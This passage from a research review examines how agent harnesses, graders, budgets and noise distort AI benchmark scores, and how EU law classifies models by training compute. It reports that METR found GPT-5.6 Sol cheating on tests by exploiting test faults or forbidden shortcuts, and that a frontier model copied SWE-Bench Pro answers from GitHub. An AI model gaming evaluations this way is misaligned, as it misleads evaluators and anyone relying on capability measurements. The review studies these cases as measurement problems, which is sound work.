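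These estimates are based on incomplete data, because HAL did not run every model under every harness. For USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, HAL has 13 models and two harnesses but only 14 pairings, so just one model ran under both. With so little overlap, the estimates depend heavily on statistical assumptions. Running every model under every harness can be affordable on a small scale. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of their grid at $216, while the much larger evaluation in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* cost more than $300,000.

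Adding tasks does little to fix a ranking that depends on the harness. As the number of tasks grows, the reliability of a model ranking approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MH}^2/n_H}$$

where $n_H$ is the number of harnesses. The interaction stays in the formula however many tasks there are, and only more harnesses can average it out. On Online-Mind2Web, unlimited extra tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Across the nine benchmarks, the largest possible improvement from tasks alone was about 0.10. A team with money for more runs on such a benchmark would usually learn more about the models by testing them under a third harness than by writing another hundred tasks.

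## What can make a measured gain misleading?

A leverage figure is the difference between two scores, so an error in either score becomes part of the reported gain. The figure looks equally plausible with or without the error, so researchers usually have to read the runs to find it. Recent audits have found serious faults even in carefully maintained benchmarks.

### A broken baseline

In the benchmark tau-bench, an agent handles requests from a simulated customer, such as changing a flight. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the agent succeeds only if the company's database ends up in the expected state. HAL, the public leaderboard discussed in the previous section, ran nine models on the airline tasks under two harnesses: Tool-Calling, written for this benchmark, and HAL's own Generalist. Tool-Calling scored 13 points higher overall on the 41 tasks that involve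 the database, which looks like leverage from a specialised harness.

Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the gap to the grader. The grader runs only when a conversation formally ends, which happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a closing message and exited without waiting for that signal, so the grader never ran and HAL recorded a zero. HAL graded 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of the Generalist's. When Liu replayed the agents' actions in the ungraded conversations and applied the benchmark's own grading rule, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, about the same as Tool-Calling's.

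The specialised harness may still have a small advantage despite that tie. Most of the correction comes from tasks in which the database should stay unchanged, which an agent could pass by doing nothing. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist's score rose only from 28% to 33%. The Generalist also still trails for seven of the nine models, though by three points or less for five of them. But the published 13-point gap came from the grader's error, which HAL's maintainers reproduced. They now mark the Generalist's scores as a lower bound.

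A baseline can also run correctly and still be poor. With the minimal harness in the experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the model often reached a plausible fix but then failed because it used up its 50 steps or lost track of earlier work. It is partly a matter of judgement whether an improvement over such a baseline counts as leverage or a repair, as with the two settings OpenAI changed on ARC-AGI-3. Researchers can reduce the problem by using a competent simple harness as the baseline and reading a sample of its failures. Liu also recommends publishing the share of runs that the grader scored. Reporting "accuracy 30%, graded 51%" would have warned readers that almost half the runs were never scored.

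### Answers and skills inside the harness

HAL tested a third harness on tau-bench, called Few-Shot, which put solved examples in the prompt. HAL withdrew the results after discovering that some of the examples were tasks from the test. In the archived scores, GPT-4.1 did better under Few-Shot than under Tool-Calling (51% against 29%), but DeepSeek V3 did worse (22% against 38%). Scores alone therefore can't reliably reveal such overlap, and someone has to compare the examples with the test tasks.

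Web access can also let a model copy published answers. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. If one harness had allowed web access and another had not, the 114-task difference could have looked like almost 16 percentage points of leverage on the 731-task benchmark.

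In other cases the harness does the work that the benchmark is supposed to test. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, audited ComtradeBench, which some of them had helped to create. An agent has to download trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the clean data. The original harness retried failed requests, removed the duplicates and submitted the result itself. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

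The researchers then gave those decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the correct ones. Across five tasks, Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.974 out of 1, while Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B scored zero. These scores still depend on more than the models' decisions. Llama could fetch most of the records, but it submitted an empty file when it had to write them all out again.

Running a harness with a script or a very weak model in place of the usual model is a useful control because it shows how much of the score comes from the harness. Held-out tasks guard against leaked answers and harnesses tuned too closely to the test, but they would not have revealed that ComtradeBench's harness was cleaning the records itself, because it could have cleaned unfamiliar records just as well.

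### Unequal budgets

A harness that allows more steps, tokens or attempts may score higher for that reason alone. HAL's tau-bench harnesses had different step limits, so even Liu's corrected comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their design.

One task that Zhang, Motaali and colleagues excluded from ComtradeBench's main results shows how much a limit can matter. The model had to write out 750 records at about 54 tokens each, or roughly 40,000 tokens in total. Some models had a limit of 6,000 output tokens and others 12,000. The score was $F_1$, which combines precision $P$ (the share of submitted records that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of correct records that the model submitted):

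$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

With 6,000 tokens, a flawless model could submit about 15% of the records. Its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.15, so it would score 0.26. With 12,000 tokens it could reach 0.46, a 20-point gain that would come entirely from the larger budget.

The same time limit can affect harnesses differently. In their comparison of harnesses, Dan and colleagues gave every run 50 minutes and repeated any run that hit the limit without passing. A slow harness would hit the limit more often and so get more attempts.

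Researchers should report token use or monetary cost alongside the score, and preferably both. In the experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 used 21% fewer tokens under the full harness than under the minimal one but cost 39% more. The full harness rewrote earlier history, so it probably lost some of the discount for reused input.

Cost figures need checking too. HAL's software recorded some model calls twice, once in an outer log entry and again in the entry nested inside it, then added both. This exactly doubled the reported cost in 70 of the 134 runs that Liu checked. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. The cost was correct in 46 other runs, so the error also distorted comparisons between systems.

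### Noise

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also tested tau-bench's four built-in harnesses on 15 retail tasks. Each cell in the table comes from one attempt at each task.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

Changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score by up to 0.267, or four tasks. But Sonnet's score under tool-calling rose from 0.733 to 0.867, or two tasks, when it was rerun with identical settings. No other combination of model and harness was rerun, so we don't know how much the other scores would vary.

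GPT-4o solved six tasks under tool-calling that it failed under ReAct, and the reverse happened on two. If the two harnesses were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time. Comparing the best of four harnesses with the worst also exaggerates the gap, because some spread would appear even if all four were identical. The strongest evidence of a real effect is that ReAct came last for all three models. If the harness made no difference, the same harness would come last for all three about one time in sixteen. But 15 tasks are too few to establish an effect or measure its size.

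If success rates are near 60%, a better test would need roughly 190 independent tasks per cell for a gap of 10 points to equal two standard errors. Using the same tasks under both harnesses can reduce that number, and repeated runs show how much the scores vary by chance. Liu cites an earlier study of coding agents in which switching harnesses changed the result on as many tasks as rerunning the same harness did.

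The reliability of ranking models across many kinds of agent work depends on the choice of tasks as well as their number. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

### Scoring work that does not exist

A program that ends without crashing usually has a normal exit status, whether or not it did anything useful. Suppose an agent has to save a report as a file. The model replies that the report is ready and requests no more tools, so the harness ends the run normally, but the file doesn't exist. A scorer that treats every normal exit as a success would give this run full marks. It would also score a harness that ends failed runs cleanly above one that crashes on them. Wang and Huang designed Mingbird's completion checks to catch this kind of failure during a run. A scorer also has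 to check for it, by opening the file and checking its contents.

ComtradeBench's original scorer had a similar flaw. It compared the number of submitted records with the number the model had reported and gave credit for mentioning retries in the log, but it never compared the records with the correct data. A set of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set, and an empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648. Correct records with a contradictory report lost about 0.4.

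This is the second half of the "double confound" in the paper's title. Under the original harness, seven models submitted identical data on a test task, so even a correct scorer gave them all full marks. When the harness was changed to let the models make the decisions, the original scorer still gave Llama 0.523 for submissions with no correct records. The scores reflected the models' work only after the researchers changed both the harness and the scorer.

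Scorers that grade form alone seem to be uncommon among well-known benchmarks. Of nine that Zhang, Motaali and colleagues classified, only ComtradeBench did so, and six mainly checked the final answer or result. But checking results has gaps too, since an agent that does nothing passes 5 of the 115 tasks in tau-bench's retail test.

Where the grader runs can also affect the score. SWE-Bench Pro originally graded code in the same environment the agent had just used, so changes outside the submitted code could affect the result. Dan and colleagues now apply the submission to a clean copy and grade it there. The old grader also wrongly failed 44 runs because it could not install its tests over files the agents had edited. Fixing the grader changed the grades even though the submitted code stayed the same.

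A grader can also change between two measurements. Liu regraded 800 saved conversations from the airline part of tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, under a newer version of the rules. The result changed for 77 of them, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking. A team that compares a new harness's score with an old published one should regrade both sets of runs with the same version of the rules.

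### Three time horizons for one model

Researchers sometimes know exactly what happened in a run but have no obvious way to score it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness.

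| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the first figure, which counts cheating as failure, would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. That figure may underestimate GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success treats the shortcut as the skill the task was meant to test. Leaving those runs out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

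The test also has few long tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It believed, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

METR also believes that the harness's prompt and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Under the standard rule, a clearer ban on shortcuts could therefore lengthen the measured time horizon without making the model any better at the work. Reporting all three figures is best here, because a single figure wouldn't show how much the result depends on the scoring rule.

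### Why the best score is only a lower bound

Suppose researchers try every harness in a set $S$ and report the best score. Then

$$\max_{H \in S} B(M,H) \;\le\; \sup_H B(M,H)$$

The right-hand side is the limit of what the model could achieve under any harness, including those nobody has built. Adding a harness to $S$ can raise the left-hand side but never lower it. So if a model fails under every harness tried so far, that doesn't prove it can't do the task. This matters when someone cites a low score as evidence of safety.

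The inequality applies to true success rates, but the highest of many noisy scores can easily exceed the true maximum, so researchers should rerun the winning harness on fresh tasks. A high score is also weak evidence about the model if the harness contains the answers or does the task itself, as the ComtradeBench script did.

The same harness brings some models closer to their limits than others. In the tau-bench experiment, few-shot was Sonnet's joint-best harness and Haiku's second-worst, although that difference could be noise. There is still reason to expect such differences, because the tool-calling harness ends the conversation if the model writes a badly formatted tool request, while ReAct lets it continue. A model prone to that error would do worse under tool-calling even if it understood the customer's problem.

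By contrast, developers often use custom harnesses for the results they publish. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists scores from a variety of these. For tau-bench's airline tasks, the Claude entries used extra instructions that encouraged the model to use its reasoning or a planning tool. The scores are therefore hard to compare across models, as they are with the provider-designed settings on ARC-AGI-3.

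### Reporting rules and the questions they answer

| Rule | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same harness for every model | Which model does best in this harness? | Whether the order would change in another |
| Crossed design | How much do the model, the harness and their pairing matter? | Whether the result holds for other models and harnesses |
| Harness card | What set-up produced the score? | How much each setting contributed |
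| Held-out tasks | Does the gain carry over to tasks the designers had not seen? | Whether it carries over to other kinds of work |
| Cost reported with score | What did the gain cost? | Whether another use of the budget would have done better |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues consider a fixed harness and a crossed design the two valid ways to compare models. The smallest crossed design runs each of two models with each of two harnesses, keeping the tasks, limits and grader the same. Of the options in the table, only a crossed design can show whether a harness helps every model or suits a particular one, but two models and two harnesses are too few to generalise from.

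They also propose the harness card, a form to accompany every published score. It has seven parts:

- **Execution:** the computing environment, network access, and limits on time and steps.
- **Tools:** the tools available, their descriptions and the form of error messages.
- **Context:** the maximum length, and how the harness shortens, stores and retrieves earlier text.
- **Scheduling:** the rules for retrying, delegating and stopping.
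- **Observability:** the records that remain after a run.
- **Verification:** the checks on the model's output.
- **Governance:** permissions and any points that require human approval.

The card for their full harness, for example, lists 50 steps, 120 seconds per step and a context limit of 32,000 tokens. Their minimal harness allowed 200,000 tokens, so a reader with both cards would see that the context limit had changed along with the checks.

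A card describes the intended setup, so it probably would not have revealed that HAL's grader was skipping half the Generalist's conversations. It would be more useful if it also included some of the figures Liu recommends, especially the share of runs graded and the grader's version.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that a better harness is a real improvement in deployment, but that anyone comparing models has to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. They are responding to the objection that this separation is artificial because customers use the two together. Hardy and colleagues similarly argue that a good match between model and harness is part of what a buyer of the complete system wants to measure, but a source of error in a ranking of models.

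The reply justifies disclosure and controlled comparisons, but because model and harness interact, a model's contribution may vary with the harness it runs in. A company choosing between two finished coding agents can test both on its own work without separating the model's contribution from the harness's. A company that wants to put a new model into its existing harness needs to know how the model performs there, which it can't learn from the model's score in the developer's harness or its average over five others.

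## Does leverage shrink as models improve, and can training move it into the weights?

A harness takes work to build, and a company may replace the model inside it several times a year. If better models need less help, much of that work quickly loses its value. On bug fixing, better models have usually gained less from an elaborate harness, but on some longer and less predictable tasks they have gained more. Training can also teach a model to do alone what the harness used to make it do.

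### Shrinking gains on bug fixes

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard scores of the same Claude models under different harnesses, using the shell-only mini-SWE-agent as the baseline.

| Harness | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent (score) | 52.8% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| SWE-agent (gain in points) | 9.6 | 4.1 | not given |
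| OpenHands (gain in points) | 13.6 | 5.5 | not given |
| Tools (gain in points) | 10.4 | 7.5 | 5.6 |

Every gain was smaller with the better model, partly because its baseline left fewer tasks unsolved. As a share of the tasks each baseline left unsolved, the gain from Tools barely changed, from 22% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 21% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The share for OpenHands fell from 29% to 16%, which the smaller number of unsolved tasks does not explain.

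Hu and colleagues also ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models under mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points (18 tasks) with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 points (8 tasks) with the strongest, a drop small enough to be chance. The DeepSeek models showed no steady decline. OpenCode barely helped DeepSeek-R1, helped V3 and V3.1 more, and led by only 34.3% to 33.7% with V4-Pro, which still had plenty of room to improve because it failed about two-thirds of the tasks.

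*LongHarness Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning over long inputs, also found that weaker models tended to gain more. With the best harness for each model, Qwen3.8-27B rose from 0% to 38.5%, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 60% to 68%. The starting score doesn't fully explain the gains, because GLM-5.3 gained 33 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 15, though both started near 10%. Choosing each model's best harness after seeing the results makes every gain look larger.

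A bad harness could still greatly reduce GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. OpenCode lowered the model's overall score from 60% to 40.5%. On a task that involved finding an unusual memo, the model scored 44% when asked directly, 100% under mini-swe-agent and 10% under OpenCode.

### A stronger model that seemed to gain more

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered a prediction before collecting data: harnesses would affect frontier models less than weaker ones. The test used GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Five models attempted 53 questions at Level 1 and 86 harder ones at Level 2, three times each, under three harnesses:

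- **ReAct** alternates between reasoning and tool calls.
- **Planner-Actor-Rater** uses the model in three roles, to plan the work, carry it out and judge the answer.
- **Planner-then-Executor** has the model write a complete plan before it uses any tools.

The main result contradicted the prediction. At Level 2, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 55.8% under ReAct and 83.7% under Planner-Actor-Rater, a difference of 28 points. But the higher score excludes 43 of the 258 runs, which a fault in Anthropic's API ended early. Counting them as failures lowers the score to 69.8% and halves the difference. Excluding them assumes they would have succeeded as often as the others, which may be too generous because the fault involved fetching web pages, so it may have affected harder questions more often.

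The table gives the Level 2 differences in percentage points. Where two figures appear, the first counts the faulty runs as failures and the second excludes them.

| Model | Best harness minus worst | Difference between the two planning harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 / 26.2 | 20.2 / 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.7 / 22.1 | 2.3 / 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.0 / 27.9 | 4.3 / 1.3 |
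| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

The claim that the most capable model gained the most applies only to the Claude models. GPT-5.5 gained at most 6 points over ReAct, and if the faulty runs count as failures, Gemini gained more than Opus.

The harnesses also had different tools: ReAct had a web browser, while the two planning harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. Starace therefore compares the two planning harnesses to isolate the effect of structure. In that comparison, the weakest model was the most sensitive to the choice of harness, and Opus was among the least sensitive. So much of Opus's 28-point gain may have come from the search tool. This tool often used the model provider's own search service, which could also explain why the gains differed between companies. There is no obvious reason for a search tool to become less valuable as models improve,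 since it supplies information that the weights lack.

At Level 1, with the faulty runs excluded, the difference between the best and worst harness fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, as predicted. Starace offers two explanations for the contrast between levels. A poor harness may waste more of a strong model's ability on hard questions, or the stronger models may have had little room to improve on the easy ones. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

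### Why the kind of task matters

Comparing the same models and harnesses on different tasks gives the clearest evidence that the task matters. Hu and colleagues also tested OpenCode on ProgramBench, in which the agent must rebuild a program from scratch and can run the original to see how it behaves.

| Model | OpenCode's lead on SWE-bench Pro | OpenCode's lead on ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.7 points | 8.8 points |
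| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.6 points | 7.3 points |

On a 70-task sample of ProgramBench, only the newest models benefited consistently, and weaker models did not gain more than stronger ones. The pattern was similar on GitTaskBench, where the agent must work out for itself how to use existing code.

Hu and colleagues explain that bug fixes usually follow a familiar routine and change only a few functions, while a ProgramBench task can require tens of thousands of lines of code. They add that developers may have trained recent models specifically on bug fixing. If so, the harness's advantage could shrink on bug fixing without shrinking on other tasks.

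Even strong models can explore a large task badly. In one example, an agent under mini-SWE-agent ran the original program 133 times, and its copy passed 25% of the tests. Under a harness with better tools and separate model runs for subtasks, the agent ran the original 43 times and its copy passed 68%. In another example, the agent under mini-SWE-agent ran the original only three times before starting to write, and its copy passed 62%. Under the better harness, it ran the original 45 times before writing and its copy passed 75%. These are selected examples, but they show how a harness can help an agent that explores too much or too little.

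A harness therefore helps most when the model can't yet do a task alone but can use the help. A weak model may be unable to use an elaborate harness, and a strong one may no longer need it. So we should expect leverage to rise and then fall as models improve, peaking later for harder tasks. This would reconcile the two trends if current models are past the peak for bug fixing but not for rebuilding whole programs.

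A simple formula shows that leverage can follow this pattern even if the harness always helps by the same amount. Let $a$ be the model's ability, $d$ the task's difficulty and $g$ the amount by which the harness makes the task easier:

$$L = \sigma(a-d+g) - \sigma(a-d), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

With $g=1$, a weak model might go from 5% to 12%, a middling one from 38% to 62% and a strong one from 88% to 95%. A smaller gain in percentage points therefore doesn't prove that the harness helps less. On the leaderboard, however, OpenHands' estimated $g$ also fell, from 0.57 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.25 with Claude 4 Sonnet, so it does seem to have helped the newer model less.

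The DeepSeek results on bug fixing fit this rise and fall, although the differences are small. Wang and Huang's own comparison across models was inconclusive about the trend, but they cite a study by Cho (2026) that fits the lower end. Models with 2 to 3 billion parameters sometimes did worse in that study with a minimal shell than with an ordinary prompt.

Some harness effects have little to do with the model's ability. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), OpenCode led with one model but scored 8 to 9 points lower than Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent when all three ran Qwen3.8-27B. This was partly because OpenCode did not continue replies that hit the output limit, which ended 34 runs. A better model that wrote longer replies could do worse under such a harness.

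### Teaching a model to work without the harness

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another system, the teacher. Gai and colleagues used a model inside a harness as the teacher. They trained students to reproduce, without the harness, the record of the teacher's work and its final answer.

They began with two small problems, writing valid strings of nested brackets (Dyck strings) and solving Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target. The teacher's model and the same-sized students each had about 680,000 parameters.

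One harness could undo the model's last step. It estimated the model's chance of reaching a valid solution before the step, $V_{\text{before}}$, and after it, $V_{\text{after}}$, then undid the step with probability

$$p_{\text{undo}} = \max\left(\varepsilon,\ 1-\frac{V_{\text{after}}}{V_{\text{before}}}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a minimum probability. If a move reduced the chance of success from 80% to 20%, the harness would undo it 75% of the time. A second harness, for Sokoban only, used the standard search algorithm A* and asked the model to narrow each position to two moves.

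No student of the same size matched its teacher. Students trained only on the records did worse than the original model, and those that started from its weights stayed close to its score. Training longer or on up to 20 times as many records made little difference.

Larger students did better. The largest outperformed the teacher that could undo steps, but even the best A* student scored 13 points below its teacher. As in the reachability example, the search algorithm handled much of the task in the A* teacher, so the student had to learn to do much more than the model had done.

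A simpler harness was easier to learn. On Dyck strings, it deleted the last four brackets whenever a checker detected a mistake. A student model learned to request these deletions and reached 97.0% accuracy, against the teacher's 99.6%. When some bracket types became more common than in training, the student's accuracy fell to 67.7% and the teacher's to 87.3%. The student still needed a small part of the harness, because software had to carry out the deletions.

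The gap also appeared with a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition mathematics. The harness had the model write 64 solutions and combine them four at a time into 16, then 4, then 1, using 85 calls in all. This raised accuracy from about 31% to 43.6%. A student of the same size, using only one call, levelled off near 36%, which is roughly 40% of the gain.

LoRA fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights. Giving the student more of these weights added only 2.2 points, and training all its weights also made little difference. A 4-billion-parameter student scored higher than the teacher. This doesn't prove the larger student learned the harness's method, because a model of that size would probably be better at mathematics anyway.

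### Learning from its own assisted answers

Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Training with Harnesses*, had more success with a different method. The student, Qwen3-8B, first writes its own answer without help. A frozen copy of the original model then processes the same answer along with material from the harness, such as similar legal cases or a plan for a maths problem. Training moves the student's probabilities towards those of this better-informed copy:

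$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|\hat y|} D\big(p_{\tilde\theta}(\cdot\mid c,\hat y_{<n}),\; p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<n})\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the task, $\hat y$ is the student's answer, $c$ is the context from the harness, $\tilde\theta$ are the frozen weights and $D$ measures how much the two distributions differ. The student is corrected on its own answers, so it trains on the mistakes it actually makes. Gai and colleagues' students instead copied finished records.

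The method's effect on leverage is clearest on two classification tasks, one about criminal charges (LawBench) and one about chemical reactions (USPTO).

| Task | Before training, without harness | Before training, with harness | After training, without harness | After training, with harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench | 55.3 | 60.2 | 69.5 | 68.4 |
| USPTO | 30.1 | 79.0 | 90.8 | 83.6 |

Before training, the harness raised the model's scores by 5 points on LawBench and 49 on USPTO. After training, the model scored higher without the harness than it had with it before training, and adding the harness back lowered its scores by 1 point on LawBench and 7 on USPTO.

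Part of this improvement came from the 10,000 labelled examples per task that the model also trained on, rather than from absorbing the harness. GRPO, an ordinary reinforcement-learning method that uses no harness, reached 90.0 on USPTO, almost the same score. On LawBench, GRPO reached only 62.4, and a method that showed the frozen copy the correct answer instead of the harness's material reached 64.3. The evidence that learning from the harness helps is therefore much stronger on LawBench than on USPTO.

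On HMMT25, a set of competition maths problems, the new method scored 10.8 points higher than the correct-answer method and 8.3 points higher than GRPO. A problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts is right. The test has only 30 problems, so a ten-point gap is about three problems.

The two papers are compatible. Comparing a case with similar ones, or planning before solving, is much easier for a model to learn than running an 85-call search in one reply. The training methods also differed, so Gai and colleagues' student models might have learned more if they had received corrections on their own answers.

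Zhao and colleagues accept that training can't replace live access to the outside world. Leverage from search engines, databases and real test results should therefore last longer than leverage from instructions to plan or check.

### From a prompt to a reasoning model

Chain of thought is the best-known example of a harness technique that became part of training. *ARC-AGI-3* dates chain-of-thought prompting to 2022 and names OpenAI's o1 and o3 as the first reasoning models to make a breakthrough on the original ARC benchmark. At first, users had to prompt the model with worked examples or a cue to reason step by step. Reasoning models learned to reason this way during training, so the same cue probably adds much less to their scores.

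Training moved the habit of writing out reasoning into the weights, but the model still uses inference compute to write that reasoning every time. The change also created a new source of leverage, because the model now had private reasoning that the harness could keep or discard, as on ARC-AGI-3.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls this pattern "system-to-model innovation". Developers first get a capability by combining a model with other components, and model builders then train a single model to provide it. Besides chain of thought and o1, CSET cites models trained for retrieval and AlphaGo Zero, which used one network to both choose moves and evaluate positions. AlphaGo Zero still ran a search program around that network, so the network absorbed only part of the system.

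These examples show that this can happen but not how often, since CSET chose cases that worked. They support CSET's practical point that people who can't afford to train a large model can still contribute to the next one, by making a useful prompt or harness from which model builders can learn what to train for.

### When a model learns inside one harness

Guo and colleagues describe a stage of development in which models learn planning, tool use and recovery in interactive environments, and developers may then revise the model and harness together. This makes the two harder to separate, because the model may learn the names of particular tools, the format of edits and how much history to expect.

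Suppose a model scores 50% in both harness A and harness B. After its developer trains it in A, it scores 70% in A and 58% in B. A's leverage over B has grown from zero to 12 points, although neither harness changed. Someone who measured leverage only after training might credit A's design for a difference that came from the model's familiarity with A. Another company could copy A exactly and get none of those 12 points with its own model.

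The 8 points gained under B are a general improvement that the model carries with it. The other 12 depend on both the new weights and A, so they can't be attributed to either alone. This interaction between model and harness makes a low score under an unfamiliar harness ambiguous. A real example is OpenAI's complaint that its models' earlier reasoning was lost on ARC-AGI-3.

Training with a harness doesn't always make a model depend on it. Zhao and colleagues' student model practised without the harness and did better without it, but a model that practises inside a harness may come to need it. Testing the new model under an unfamiliar harness, and the harness with another company's model, would show how much of the gain the model and the harness each keep when separated.

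## Should an AI system be classified by its weights?

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on the most capable models, which it identifies mainly by how much computation went into their training. Changing the harness doesn't change that amount, so a better harness can make a model much more capable without moving it into a stricter legal class. How much this matters depends on what the classification is for and whether anyone later tests the model with a good harness.

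### What European law counts

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. Roughly, a model is the weights, while a system is a product that contains the weights and the harness. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the rules for models. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. Three of the tests in the guidelines use training compute.

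| Training compute | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| Above $10^{23}$ FLOP, for a model that generates language, or images or video from text | The model probably counts as general-purpose, so its provider must document it and have a copyright policy |
| Above $10^{25}$ FLOP | A presumption of systemic risk, so the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure |
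| A change that uses more than a third of the original training compute | Whoever made the change probably becomes the provider of the changed model |

The presumption of systemic risk is a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider can dispute it but has to supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below $10^{25}$ FLOP if it concludes, using criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. A harness could influence the classification in both cases, because the guidelines advise providers who dispute the presumption to report the model's expected tool use and context length, and training compute is only one of the criteria for designation.

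The compute counted toward the $10^{25}$ threshold includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the production of any private synthetic data, even data the developer discards. It excludes evaluations and the training of a teacher model used for distillation. A company that trained a student on records from a harness, as Gai and colleagues did, would have to count the compute used by the calls that produced those records if it kept them private, but not the teacher's training, which may have used far more.

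### Can building a harness make a company a model provider?

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Some harnesses might seem to pass that test, given how much they raise scores. But the Commission's indicator for a significant change is training compute. If the original model took $C$ FLOP to train and the modification took $m$, the indicator is

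$$m > \frac{C}{3}$$

A harness doesn't train the model, so $m$ is zero and the harness can never meet this condition, however large the gain. If the company can't find out or estimate $C$, the right-hand side is replaced by a fixed number. For a model with systemic risk, that number is a third of $10^{25}$, or about $3.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP, which a harness also can't reach.

Because the one-third figure is only an indicator and the Commission promises to assess individual cases, a lawyer could argue that a particular harness changes a model's capabilities enough to count. The argument looks weak, because a harness doesn't change the model itself. The guidelines also have a separate category for a company that builds someone else's model into a product. It may be the provider of an AI system, with the duties that apply to systems.

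Light fine-tuning also falls below the European Commission's one-third threshold. Training Toolformer to use tools took about 0.1% of the original training compute, yet on some tests it improved performance as much as increasing the training compute more than 20-fold would have. The Commission chose one third because it expects a change of that size to alter a model significantly. That is a reasonable assumption, but smaller changes may do so too. The Commission also accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold, and it may revise its approach.

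California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, did mention surrounding software. It covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost above $100 million and, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), copies of such models "combined with other software". The bill would therefore have applied to a harness around a covered model, but not to one that raised a smaller, uncovered model to the same performance.

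### What the Code of Practice requires of evaluations

The harness matters much more once a model is classified as having systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives providers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk, not to AI systems. Even so, providers who sign it agree to consider the reasonably foreseeable software that others may build the model into and the reasonably foreseeable computing resources available when it runs. The chapter also lists access to tools as a possible source of risk.

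The most specific requirements concern elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance. The UK's AI Security Institute, in AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, likewise counts both careful prompts and access to tools as ways of finding the upper limit of what a model can do. Under the Code, evaluators have to meet at least two standards:

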